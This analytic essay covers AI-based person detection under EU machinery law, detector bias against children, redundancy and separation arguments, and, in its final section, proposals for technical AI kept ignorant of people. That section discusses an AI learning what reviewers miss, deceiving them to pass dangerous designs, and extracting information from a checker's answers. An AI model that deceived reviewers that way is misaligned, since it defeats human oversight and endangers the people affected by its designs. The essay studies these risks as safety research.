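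For now the dispute makes little practical difference to a camera that detects people. Even if the camera isn't self-evolving, it is still a device for detecting persons, so its maker can avoid using a notified body only by fully applying standards that cover its AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by a French organisation for occupational risks, reports that no such standards are available yet. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) say that certificates issued under the old law remain valid until they expire, but products may need a supplementary certificate for the new AI requirements.

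The EU's AI Act would have imposed a second set of requirements on the same cameras. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. The Act still defines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, but its technical requirements no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

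Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that this temporarily leaves machinery makers without specific duties on matters such as training data and bias. That is correct, but these duties would have been missing until August 2028 even if the rules had not moved to another law, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's own requirements for products from August 2027 to that date. In the meantime, notified bodies will have to judge learned detectors against general safety requirements.

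### Which products have certificates

Several certified devices that seem to recognise people only measure distance. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* says that SICK's outdoorScan3 stops a machine when it detects a person in the danger zone, but the device would also stop the machine for a crate. The scanner is certified under the sensor specification IEC TS 62998 to work reliably in rain, snow and fog. SICK's *safeVisionary2 3D safety camera*, which reaches PL c, measures distances in three dimensions by timing reflected light, and it doesn't identify objects either.

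Certified recognition of people is much rarer. In April 2025 the Czech company Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* that its NeuraSafe camera had achieved SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. When the camera detects a person in a critical zone, it can stop the machine, keep it from starting or warn the operator. Invanta calls it the world's first certified camera sensor of its kind.

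SIL 1 is the lowest integrity level and allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures as PL d, so the camera alone could not provide a safety function that needs PL d. Invanta didn't name the certifier or explain how the chance of the network missing someone was assessed. If the rating covers only faults in the electronics and ordinary software, it provides little evidence about missed detections, the most important failure in a learned detector.

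Other certificates cover cameras that help a driver. LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified* reports that the accident insurer for the construction industry certified the German company's camera on 27 March 2025 under two sets of test principles for construction machines. The announcement gives no performance or integrity level. The company's *World innovation* describes a newer model that checks its own lens for dirt and sends its data over a link rated ASIL B, a car-industry safety level. That rating does not cover the camera's recognition function.

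The German researchers Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that conventional safeguards often restrict autonomous machines too much. Their institute, Fraunhofer IKS, has built a prototype that distinguishes people from other objects near robots. The prototype, described in *PROTECT*, is not a certified product.

### People whom detectors miss more often

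A detector's average miss rate, the share of pedestrians it fails to find, can hide large differences between groups. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of street images in which each pedestrian had a label for age, sex or skin tone. On average the miss rate was 20.14% higher for children than for adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection.

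The result for children agrees with *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), which found that older detectors also did clearly worse on children. This may be partly because children take up less of the image, but that doesn't make the failure less dangerous.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Bias Behind the Wheel* found similar average miss rates for people with light and dark skin, and for men and women. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites an earlier study in which two widely used detectors, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, were correct more often for people with light skin. It also cites evidence that differences are larger at night. If so, an average over day and night could hide a gap that appears only in poor light.

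All these tests used research detectors on single images. A robotaxi tracks people over many images and usually has lidar as well, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a real car would miss a child. But they do show that a maker can't assume a good average detection rate applies to everyone.

The studies compared ages, sexes and skin tones, but not postures or wheelchair use, and the best-known evidence on wheelchairs is an anecdote. Jutta Treviranus, who runs a research centre on inclusive design in Toronto, tested how several learned driving models responded to a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. Treviranus reported that every model's decision was to drive through her friend, and that training on more images of wheelchair users made the models more confident in that decision. The anecdote doesn't provide a miss rate, but it shows how more data can make a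 model worse for someone who moves in an unusual way.

Certification tests may not reveal such gaps. DGUV Test's procedure for construction machines uses only an adult-sized person who stands or kneels, so a camera can pass without being tested on a small child or someone in a wheelchair. This test is defensible for a closed building site but not for a street.

### Can a learned detector carry the safety case?

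Some engineers think that a learned detector should never be the only thing protecting a person. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) examines driverless freight trains and concludes from published performance data that a single learned sensor cannot reach SIL 3. It proposes two independent channels and a voter that reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both channels report an obstacle but at different distances, the voter uses the shorter one.

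If each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle once in a million cases. But if the channels share just 5% of their misses, the pair misses about one obstacle in 20,000, or 50 times as many. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest using two differently trained networks as the channels, which seems optimistic if both learned from similar images. A camera and a lidar that only measures distance are less likely to fail on the same person.

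Others think that a learned detector can perform a safety function if it has enough supporting safety measures. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) links five ways of supporting a learned component to clauses in existing safety standards. A designer can monitor its output, add redundant components, assess how the developers built it, measure its dangerous failure rate, or show that it has a record of safe use. Each has limits. A monitor can detect a dirty lens more easily than a person in an unfamiliar posture, and Tesla's check for poor visibility failed to detect common conditions in some crashes. A record of safe use applies only to the version of the component that was used.

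The two positions are closer than they seem, because adding an independent distance sensor means the safety case no longer depends on the learned detector alone. They differ mainly over whether every channel may be learned. On current evidence, at least one channel should not be learned, because nobody can reliably show in advance that two networks won't miss the same unusual person.

The evidence needed to certify a learned detector also depends on what its output can do. If a camera can only trigger stops in addition to a laser scanner's, a person the camera misses still has the scanner's full protection. If the camera can cancel the scanner's stop for anything it classifies as a pallet, it has to meet the full performance level, because labelling a person as a pallet removes that protection.

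A camera held to a lower standard of proof could still make muting safer. The designer would keep the two photocells that let a pallet through a light curtain, but also require the camera to classify the object as a pallet before the curtain switches off. If the camera mistook a person for a pallet, that person would be no worse off than with the photocells alone. If it mistook a pallet for a person, the machine would stop unnecessarily.

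## Must machines either be kept apart from people or model them?

Mines and driverless metros protect people mainly by keeping them out, while robotaxis have to notice pedestrians and work out where they are going. It is tempting to conclude that every dangerous machine has to do one or the other. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Some machines with enough energy to injure people share a space with them.
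2. Such a machine reliably avoids injuring people only if they stay out of its reach or its behaviour depends on their presence.
3. A machine's behaviour can depend on people's presence only if it models people.

Therefore, a machine of this kind is reliably safe only if it is kept apart from people or models them.

The conclusion follows if "models people" means the same thing throughout. "Share a space" has to mean only working on the same site, because a caged robot shares a factory with workers who stay out of its reach.

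### Machines too weak to injure anyone

A force-limited robot need not be kept apart from people or model them, because it lacks the energy to injure anyone in normal contact, even a person it has not detected.

A defender of the argument can reply that few useful vehicles are this weak. A 30 kg delivery robot at 1.5 metres per second has about 34 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,500 kg car at 40 mph has about 240,000 joules, roughly 7,000 times as much.

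A weak machine can also cause injuries through a more powerful one. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light in Tallinn, Estonia, and a bus driver braked sharply to avoid it. Standing passengers fell and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship Technologies, which operates the robot, said the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the position of the lights, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The robot needed to read the traffic light correctly or give way to the bus. Making it softer or better at recognizing pedestrians would not have helped the passengers.

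Even a gentle push may injure someone by making them fall, and limits on contact force do not cover the fall. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports a lawsuit by a parking attendant who alleges that a Starship robot knocked her to the ground in 2023. The allegation is unproven.

Force limiting is therefore a real exception, but only where the robot is weak, its surroundings are harmless and people can keep their balance.

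### People who keep out of the way

A machine can have a good safety record without reacting to anyone if people rarely come near it or always move aside. Trains usually can't stop in time for someone on the track, but people mostly stay off it. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites several studies in which passers-by also cleared a path for robots and adapted to their movements.

A machine that avoids hitting people only by luck can look reliably safe per hour of operation, but not per encounter with a person. Suppose a driverless truck with no sensors runs 6,000 hours a year, and someone strays into its path once in 200 years. It would hit at most one person in 1.2 million hours, but the person who strayed would have no protection. ISO's rule that designers must assume a hazard will eventually cause harm suggests measuring safety per encounter, which would rule out luck as a safeguard.

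Warning signs depend on someone maintaining them and on people paying attention. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes a factory whose welding robots had no safety gates or floor mats. Someone had painted the robots' reach on the floor, but the paint had faded. Operators went close to an arm about 30 times a day to clean the welding tip.

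People are also poor judges of how much room they need. Helander and Karwan summarise experiments in which the Japanese researcher Mitsuo Nagamachi asked people to stand as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe.

| Speed of the arm | Median distance people chose | Time the arm needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s | 1.3 cm | 0.09 s |
| 46 cm/s | 19.5 cm | 0.42 s |

In a separate Japanese experiment, a robot unexpectedly moved towards the people controlling it, who took an average of 0.53 seconds to release the button. At either speed in the table, an arm that kept going would have hit a typical person before they could react. The researchers used a reaction time of 1.42 seconds to allow for slower people. The usual speed limit for teaching a robot is 25 cm per second, which Helander and Karwan call "clearly arbitrary". An arm moving at that speed travels about 35 cm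 in 1.42 seconds.

Nagamachi also asked people how dangerous it would be to pick up a part from under the arm while the robot paused. They judged pauses of three or four seconds completely safe at every arm speed, although Nagamachi thought that even these would be unsafe in a real factory. The participants were students in a laboratory, and Helander and Karwan suspect that the set-up encouraged them to call the longer pauses safe. But workers have died after a stationary robot started again, so factory workers could plausibly make the same mistake.

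People also have to notice a machine to avoid it. *Vehicle Motion Alarms* cites early US figures in which hybrid cars, which are very quiet at low speed, were twice as likely as petrol cars to hit pedestrians. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that people rely partly on hearing to notice cars. Blind people often have no other way to tell that a car is coming. Many newer electric cars make a warning sound.

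### Trust makes people less careful

A machine that behaves well gives people less reason to watch it. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested this with a simulated driverless car that had a band of lights to show it was giving way. Participants walked in a virtual street and decided when to cross. For 36 trials, the car always slowed when the lights came on. In the next trial, the lights came on but the car continued at 30 mph, and 19 of the 53 people in the analysis were on the road when it passed.

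After 12 more normal trials, the car failed again, and this time only five people were on the road. The first failure had made most participants more careful, but on a real street it could have killed them. All the participants were aged 18 to 35, and the researchers had told them that the lights meant the car was yielding. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can trust a signal too much than of how often they would in traffic.

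Trust also grows without any signal. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, Haney, Ammons and Choi had 56 people load boxes onto a virtual warehouse robot. Their trust rose and their surprise fell over the trials. The same researchers found a similar pattern with a virtual robot arm in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, where people also moved their hands faster in later trials. Neither robot could hurt anyone, so it was reasonable for people to relax, but doing the same beside a real robot that fails only rarely would be dangerous.

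Pedestrians may already be less cautious around driverless cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey of 493 people who said they were more willing to cross in front of a driverless car than a human-driven one in risky situations. Survey answers may not match what people do on the street, though.

In the best-known experiment on overtrust, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, all 26 participants followed a robot during a staged fire, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports possible explanations other than overtrust, such as politeness or a suspicion that the fire wasn't real. The experiment also tested only whether people follow a robot's directions, so it is weak evidence about people standing in front of a moving machine.

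People's own avoidance works best with machines they know won't stop, such as trains, and is least dependable with machines that nearly always stop, because people learn to rely on them to stop. Reliable safety therefore still requires either distance or a response from the machine, as long as "reliable" applies to each encounter.

### Machines that stop for anything

The premise that a machine has to model people is much weaker. A light curtain makes a machine respond to people's presence, but it reacts in the same way to a crate.

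Moving robots can work like this too. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a computer to prove that a robot can avoid hitting obstacles without knowing what they are. Their basic guarantee, passive safety, is that the robot never touches an obstacle while it is moving. For a robot travelling at constant speed, the distance to every obstacle must exceed

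d = v² / 2b + Vv / b + ε(v + V)

Here v is the robot's speed, b is its deceleration, V is the obstacle's top speed and ε is the delay before the robot can react. This is the same distance as in speed and separation monitoring, without the allowances for reach and measurement errors. Calculating it requires only one assumption about people, which is their top speed.

A defender can object that stopping is sometimes dangerous or useless. Mitsch and colleagues point out that passive safety allows a robot to stop where an approaching person or vehicle can no longer avoid it. They therefore also prove a stricter guarantee that leaves others enough room to stop. It adds V² / (2B) + τV to the distance, where B is the other party's deceleration and τ is their reaction time. In a crowd, these distances overlap and the robot freezes. *Walking with Robots* describes driverless cars that halt for no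 obvious reason, then start moving just as another driver does.

The defender also replies that V, B and τ are themselves a model of people. The same is true of the walking speed and finger width used to position a light curtain. This reply is correct, but it changes what the conclusion means.

### What counts as a model

A well-known idea in control theory seems to support the defender. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system, such as a thermostat that keeps a room warm, must be a model of that system. If so, a machine that keeps people safe must be a model of people.

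Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the original proof covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Using a different definition of a model, they prove more broadly that whenever a device keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the device's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, and these beliefs change consistently as new signals arrive.

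For each state of a machine behind a light curtain, the observer lists the situations in which people are safe. While the machine is running, people are safe only if nobody is close enough to reach it before it stops. Once it has stopped, they are safe anywhere. The observer can describe the running state as a belief that the area is clear, which the machine gives up when something breaks the beam.

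But Virgo and colleagues stress that such a model can be trivial. Even a doorstop has one under their definition, although it has no sensors and its "beliefs" never change. A robot in a locked cage is similar, since an observer can say it always believes that nobody is inside. If this counts as modelling people, a machine kept apart from people also models them, and the argument's two options are no longer alternatives.

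The argument therefore depends on which of the three senses of "model of people" it uses:

- If a model can consist of fixed assumptions made by a designer, the conclusion is true but says very little, because fences, light curtains and force limits all depend on such assumptions.
- If a model has to include a learned category for people, the conclusion is false, because a light curtain protects people without one.
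- If a model has to predict what people will do, the conclusion is false in general but may hold for fast machines in crowded places.

### A robot, a truck and a car

Three invented cases show when prediction becomes necessary. The distances in the table come from Mitsch and colleagues' formula for passive safety, with a person walking at 1.6 metres per second. The robot brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, the truck at 2 after 0.5 seconds, and the car at 7 after 0.3 seconds.

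| | Soft delivery robot on a pavement | 200-tonne truck in an empty pit | Car beside a crowded kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 m/s | 40 km/h | 40 mph |
| Kinetic energy | 34 J | 12 million J | 240,000 J |
| Distance it must keep | 1.8 m | 46 m | 33 m |
| People within that distance | Several | One at most | Dozens |
| Cost of a false stop | A late delivery | A few minutes of haulage | Blocked traffic or a crash from behind |

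The 30 kg delivery robot would hardly move on a busy pavement if it had to stay 1.8 metres from everyone. With about 19 cm of soft material at the front, a bump would stay within ISO's limit for a leg, so the robot could move slowly among people without recognising them. It would still need to stay out of the road unless it could deal with traffic.

In the pit, a lost surveyor is walking along the haul road without a beacon. The mine's entry controls have failed, and she may wrongly assume that a driver has seen her. The truck can still avoid hitting her if it stops for any solid object and detects it at least 46 metres ahead, or 86 metres on a wet road that halves its braking. It will sometimes stop for a boulder, but this does little harm because the road is usually empty. The truck has less need than the car to recognise people, even though it has about 50 times the energy.

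A driverless car can't stay 33 metres from a crowd standing beside its lane. A city could put up a railing, or the car could slow to about 11 mph. At that speed it can stop within a second, before someone standing 2 metres to the side of its path could walk into it. To continue at 40 mph without a railing, it has to predict who will stay on the kerb.

Even good prediction may not make that speed safe. Suppose the car passes 1,000 people per mile, one in 10,000 steps out in front of it, and the software fails to predict 1% of those who do. On average, once every 1,000 miles, someone would step out whom the software had failed to predict. The original argument leaves out the better solution, which is to slow down.

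### When stopping for everything is too expensive

Helander and Karwan give a formula for when a worker should press a robot's stop button, and it applies equally well to a machine's software. The machine should stop when the evidence is at least β times as likely in a dangerous encounter as in a harmless one:

β = g(1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of encounters that are dangerous, and g is the loss from a false stop divided by the loss from failing to stop for a person.

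If one in 100 objects on the haul road is a person, and hitting someone is 100,000 times worse than a false stop, then β is about 0.001 and the truck should stop for almost anything. For the car, if one in 10,000 people at the kerb steps out, and hitting someone is 1,000 times worse than a false stop, then β is about 10. The car should brake hard only for a sign, such as a step towards the road, that is at least ten times as common among people about to step out as among those who are not.

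Higher energy makes hitting someone worse, which lowers β and favours stopping. Crowding lowers p when most people nearby are in no danger, which favours continuing. A long stopping distance forces the machine to decide earlier, when the evidence is weaker and more people are within range. The worse the consequences of a false stop, the higher β is.

| Safeguard | Sense of "model of people" | When it is no longer enough |
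|---|---|---|
| Fence and interlock | Fixed assumptions about reach | Someone has to work inside |
| Presence sensor or distance monitoring | Fixed assumptions about body size and speed | Crowds, or stops that are dangerous |
| Force limits | Fixed assumptions about pain and injury | High energy, sharp parts or falls |
| Recognition of people | Learned category | Unusual people or postures, or a need to know where someone is going |
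| Path prediction | Predicted movement | Sudden changes of direction at high speed |

The argument fails as a general rule because machines that share a space with people can protect them by using little force or by stopping for anything in the way. These safeguards rely on assumptions about people, but those assumptions are no more a model than the ones used to design a fence. The argument is right about a narrower case. A machine that moves fast beside many people, and can't do its job if it stops for each of them, must be separated from them, slow down or predict what they will do.

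## Caged robots as an analogy for AI that knows nothing about people

A robot in a locked cell can work for years without any information about people. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building advanced AI that would do technical work, such as designing materials or machines, while its developers kept information about people away from it. This is meant to make the AI less able to deceive or manipulate anyone. Comparing it to a caged robot is misleading because the cage, not the robot's lack of information, protects people from the robot.

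### Technical AI without human models

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on a reference site about making advanced AI safe, describes an AI that does not model minds in more detail than an approved list of models allows. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks set by its user, and "behaviorist" refers to the school of psychologists who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. A behaviorist genie could still have a crude model of its user, but not one good enough to predict which argument would persuade them.

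Arbital's proposal is meant to reduce several dangers. The easiest to understand is manipulation, because to mislead an engineer, an AI has to predict what the engineer will check and believe. A very detailed simulation of a person might also be conscious, so running and deleting it could be wrong in itself. An AI that understands minds, including its own, may find it easier to improve itself. The last danger is that an AI might model distant, hostile superintelligences and be influenced by them. This is much more speculative than manipulation, and the case for the proposal doesn't need it.

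*Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, put the same restriction into a story about a world that has planned a limited AI for emergencies. The story's rules, reproduced in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, also require the AI to learn only what it needs for its task and to keep different subjects apart. For example, it should not reason about its operators while it works out how to build a tiny mechanical gripper.

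A version known as STEM AI would learn only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. This might be easier than inspecting a general AI. A system that solves equations doesn't need a detailed model of people, so inspectors would only have to check whether it had one. They would expect a system that advises people to have such a model, and would have to judge whether the system was using it to help or to manipulate.

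The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes mostly mixed success with another way of preventing manipulation, which is training models not to produce manipulative answers. Rewarding true statements, for instance, requires developers to define truth, and it can accidentally reward subtler deception. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tuning AI systems to human preferences tends to make them flatter users at the expense of the truth. It instead proposes Scientist AI, a system that could know about people but would have no goals of its own.

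Arbital accepts that keeping an AI ignorant of people is a very severe restriction, that it rules out many obvious ways of teaching an AI what people value, and that most other safety problems would remain. STEM AI also could not help researchers make other AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about what people want. It might even make matters worse by speeding up technology without speeding up safety research.

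In a comment on the Arbital entry, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says the idea is unlikely to matter soon, because people probably won't give up so much usefulness for safety. This is a strong objection, at least for companies that sell general assistants. Christiano also doubts that the restriction would help much. He argues that if an AI behaves well until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. That may be true, but it is a weaker objection. Engineers try to make a robot's controls reliable, but they also put a fence around the robot because they can't be sure they have found every fault.

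### Keeping people out of the data

Some scientific systems already contain very little information about people. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, and a program can learn the board game Go by playing against itself.

Leading general models are very different, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models learn to simulate many kinds of characters during pretraining, the first stage of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. If they are right, the assistant is built from a model of people, and a developer could hardly remove that model and keep the assistant.

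A developer who wanted a language model without human models would therefore probably have to train a new one on filtered text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering on medical content. They used a classifier to find medical words and passages and hid only these from the models during training. On two sets of medical exam questions, their largest filtered models did about as well as guessing, while their scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall. An ordinary model could match the filtered models' performance on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

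This is encouraging for the proposal, but text about people is much harder to filter out than text about medicine. Most documents don't discuss medicine, but nearly all have a human author, and many describe what someone wanted, believed or did. Even a physics paper shows how its writers try to convince their readers. Suppose a developer starts with 10 trillion words, 30% of them about people, and a filter removes 99.9% of those. The model would still be trained on 3 billion words about people, the equivalent of 30,000 long books.

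Language models can learn from small remnants in their training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model, picked up some basic French from fragments in documents otherwise in English.

Filtering out people might also damage the model's understanding of language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 language models on working out what someone believes, wants or feels, and on working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68, and scores for reasoning about minds predicted scores for implied meaning better than general language tests did. Experiments on the models' internal units also gave suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms.

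The evidence is tentative because models that are better at one task tend to be better at most others, and controlling for two general language tests can't fully account for that. If the abilities do share mechanisms, a model with no knowledge of minds would often misinterpret requests in ordinary English. This would matter less for a system that receives its instructions as equations.

An AI can also get information about people after training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained without data on a subject could still use information about it when someone included it with a question. A user who pastes in a client's complaints about a noisy office has told the AI something about people. Human feedback can also reveal how reviewers think, especially if they comment on how the AI reached an answer. Scoring only the answer reveals less about them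 but gives them less influence over the AI's reasoning.

Under Arbital's requirements, someone, or some part of the AI, would have to notice every attempt to model a human or anything humans have affected. That includes almost everything an engineer works with. For example, the height of a chair is evidence about the length of people's legs, and a warning label is evidence about what people tend to overlook.

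Developers could instead keep a sensitive subject in the training data and change what a model learns about it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with text about AI. Adding artificial documents in which AI behaves well made models choose badly less often in multiple-choice tests, even without filtering out existing text about AI. The experiment did not vary what models read about people, so it doesn't show whether a similar approach would make models less manipulative.

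### Matching the parts

The comparison with a robot cell is easiest to judge one part at a time.

| Robot cell | AI without human models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't know where people are | The AI doesn't know how people think | The robot's ignorance is dangerous, while the AI's is meant to protect people |
| The fence keeps people away from the robot | The restricted domain keeps information about people away from the AI | A fence blocks bodies, and a restricted domain blocks information |
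| The gate lets workers in, and opening it stops the robot | The output channel lets designs out | A design starts to affect people only after it has left |
| The maintenance worker goes inside to fix a fault | The user asks questions and corrects the answers | The worker risks being hit, and the user risks being manipulated |

The most important difference is in the first row. A robot needs a fence because it cannot detect people, and one that could detect them reliably would often need less fencing. The AI proposal instead uses the system's lack of knowledge about people as the safeguard.

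An AI's ignorance of people can be a safeguard because it makes harms that depend on understanding them, such as manipulation, less likely. A robot arm can crush a worker without any information about them, so ignorance does not prevent accidents of this kind and may cause more of them.

Anonymous marking is a closer analogy than a cage for AI that knows nothing about people. An examiner who doesn't know whose paper they are marking can't favour a friend unless they recognise the handwriting, but they can still mark the paper wrongly.

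An AI's effects can also extend further than a caged robot's. The fence normally protects people outside it, however bad the robot's program is, though a part can fly out if something goes wrong. An AI's designs are meant to be used elsewhere, and they can affect people who have never used the AI. An emergency stop halts a robot arm, but switching off the AI doesn't change a duct that builders have already installed in 200 hotels.

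People who design a robot's fence use their knowledge of human bodies. The restricted domain contains no such knowledge about the people who will live with the AI's designs, so someone has to check each design for its effects on them.

### A ventilation system with two things missing

Suppose an optimiser, a program that searches for the best design by some measure, plans the ventilation for a small hotel. It has to supply enough fresh air to every room at the lowest yearly cost:

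minimise c(x), subject to q<sub>i</sub>(x) ≥ r<sub>i</sub> for every room i

Here x is the design, c(x) is its yearly cost, q<sub>i</sub>(x) is the air it delivers to room i, and r<sub>i</sub> is the air the room needs. The formula has no term for noise or escape routes, so the optimiser would choose a design that saves one euro however much noise it adds. These are three possible designs, with invented figures.

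| Design | Yearly cost | Noise in the bedrooms | Free width of the escape corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ducts with fast-moving air | €8,000 | 50 dB | 1.5 m |
| Wide ducts along the corridor wall | €9,000 | 30 dB | 0.7 m |
| Wide ducts above the ceiling | €11,000 | 30 dB | 1.5 m |

The optimiser chooses the narrow ducts because they are cheapest. A reviewer realises that the noise would keep guests awake and adds a limit of 35 dB. The optimiser then chooses the ducts along the corridor wall, which are quiet but would slow people down in a fire. If the building code requires a free corridor width of 1.2 metres, that design fails too, and the optimiser moves the ducts above the ceiling.

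The final design lets guests sleep and escape, although the optimiser has no concept of sleep or fire, only two more numerical limits to meet. These limits are a designer's fixed assumptions about people, like the finger widths that engineers use to place a light curtain. The original formula also contained such an assumption, because the air a room needs depends on how many people will be in it.

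Each correction fixed only the problem someone had noticed. Solving the noise problem created the one in the corridor, and a design that meets both limits might still blow smoke into the corridor during a fire. A code can cover hazards its writers anticipated, but the more unusual the design is, the more the reviewer has to work out alone.

Suppose an AI with no model of people produces 1,000 designs, 100 of them dangerous to people, and reviewers catch 95% of the dangerous ones. Five dangerous designs get through. An AI that understood people's needs might produce only 10 dangerous designs, and reviewers working at the same rate would miss 0.5 of them on average.

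But an AI that understands people could also learn what reviewers overlook. If it deceived them successfully, all 10 dangerous designs might get through. Let p be the probability that it does. If every dangerous design is equally harmful, the AI without human models is safer when

10p + 0.5(1 − p) > 5

which means when p is above about 47%. If a deliberately hidden danger does 100 times as much harm as an accidental one, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. People who disagree about the proposal may therefore agree about how often an ignorant AI would make mistakes, and disagree about how likely deception is and how bad it would be.

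The rules in Yudkowsky's story allow for a separate checker that answers only yes or no to whether a solution has unwanted side effects. The optimiser, which searches for solutions, never uses those answers. In the hotel example, the checker could know a lot about people while the optimiser knew nothing about them.

Keeping the answers from the optimiser matters because even yes-or-no answers carry information, and twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities. An optimiser that adjusted its designs after every answer could gradually learn what a particular reviewer accepts, including the dangers that reviewer tends to miss. It would get much less information from a written limit of 35 dB.

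### What the cage gets right

The best argument for the analogy is that a limit is easier to verify when it doesn't depend on the machine's judgement. An inspector can measure the gaps in a fence without understanding the robot's program. Similarly, an inspector could read the full list of quantities the hotel optimiser uses and confirm that none of them describes how guests or reviewers think. Nobody would have to predict how the optimiser would use such information, because it wouldn't have any.

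This advantage shrinks as the system becomes more general. A model trained on billions of words of filtered text has no short list of inputs to inspect. Tests can show that it fails certain questions about people, but not that it has learned nothing about them. A very capable system might also infer a good deal about people from little evidence. The comparison with a fence is therefore fair for a narrow optimiser with fixed inputs, but it overstates how reliable filtering is for a language model.

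The analogy also helps predict where trouble will start. Many robot-related deaths happen during maintenance. For an AI without models of humans, the equivalent moments are when a user has to explain what people need, correct a design that ignored them, or ask for something outside the technical domain. Each gives the AI information that its developers tried to keep out. Workers check that a robot's cell is empty before restarting the robot, and the equivalent for the AI would be to delete what the user supplied before it starts the next task.

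Inconvenience makes such exceptions more common. If an AI kept designing noisy hotels, its users would be tempted to paste in guest reviews and let it work out the rest, just as factory workers are tempted to bypass a safeguard that gets in their way. Developers could reduce the temptation by making it quick to add a simple limit, such as 35 dB in the bedrooms, which would correct the design without telling the AI much about the guests.
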